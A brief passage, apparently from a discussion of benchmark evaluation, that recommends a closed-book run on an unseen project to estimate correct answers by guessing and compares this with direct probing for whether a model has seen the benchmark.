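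If a team can add only one test to the two scores, it should probably be the closed-book run on an unseen project. This run takes little extra work once the questions exist, and it estimates how often the model answers correctly by guessing, which the two scores don't show. Direct probing is better if the team mainly wants to know whether the model has seen the benchmark itself.
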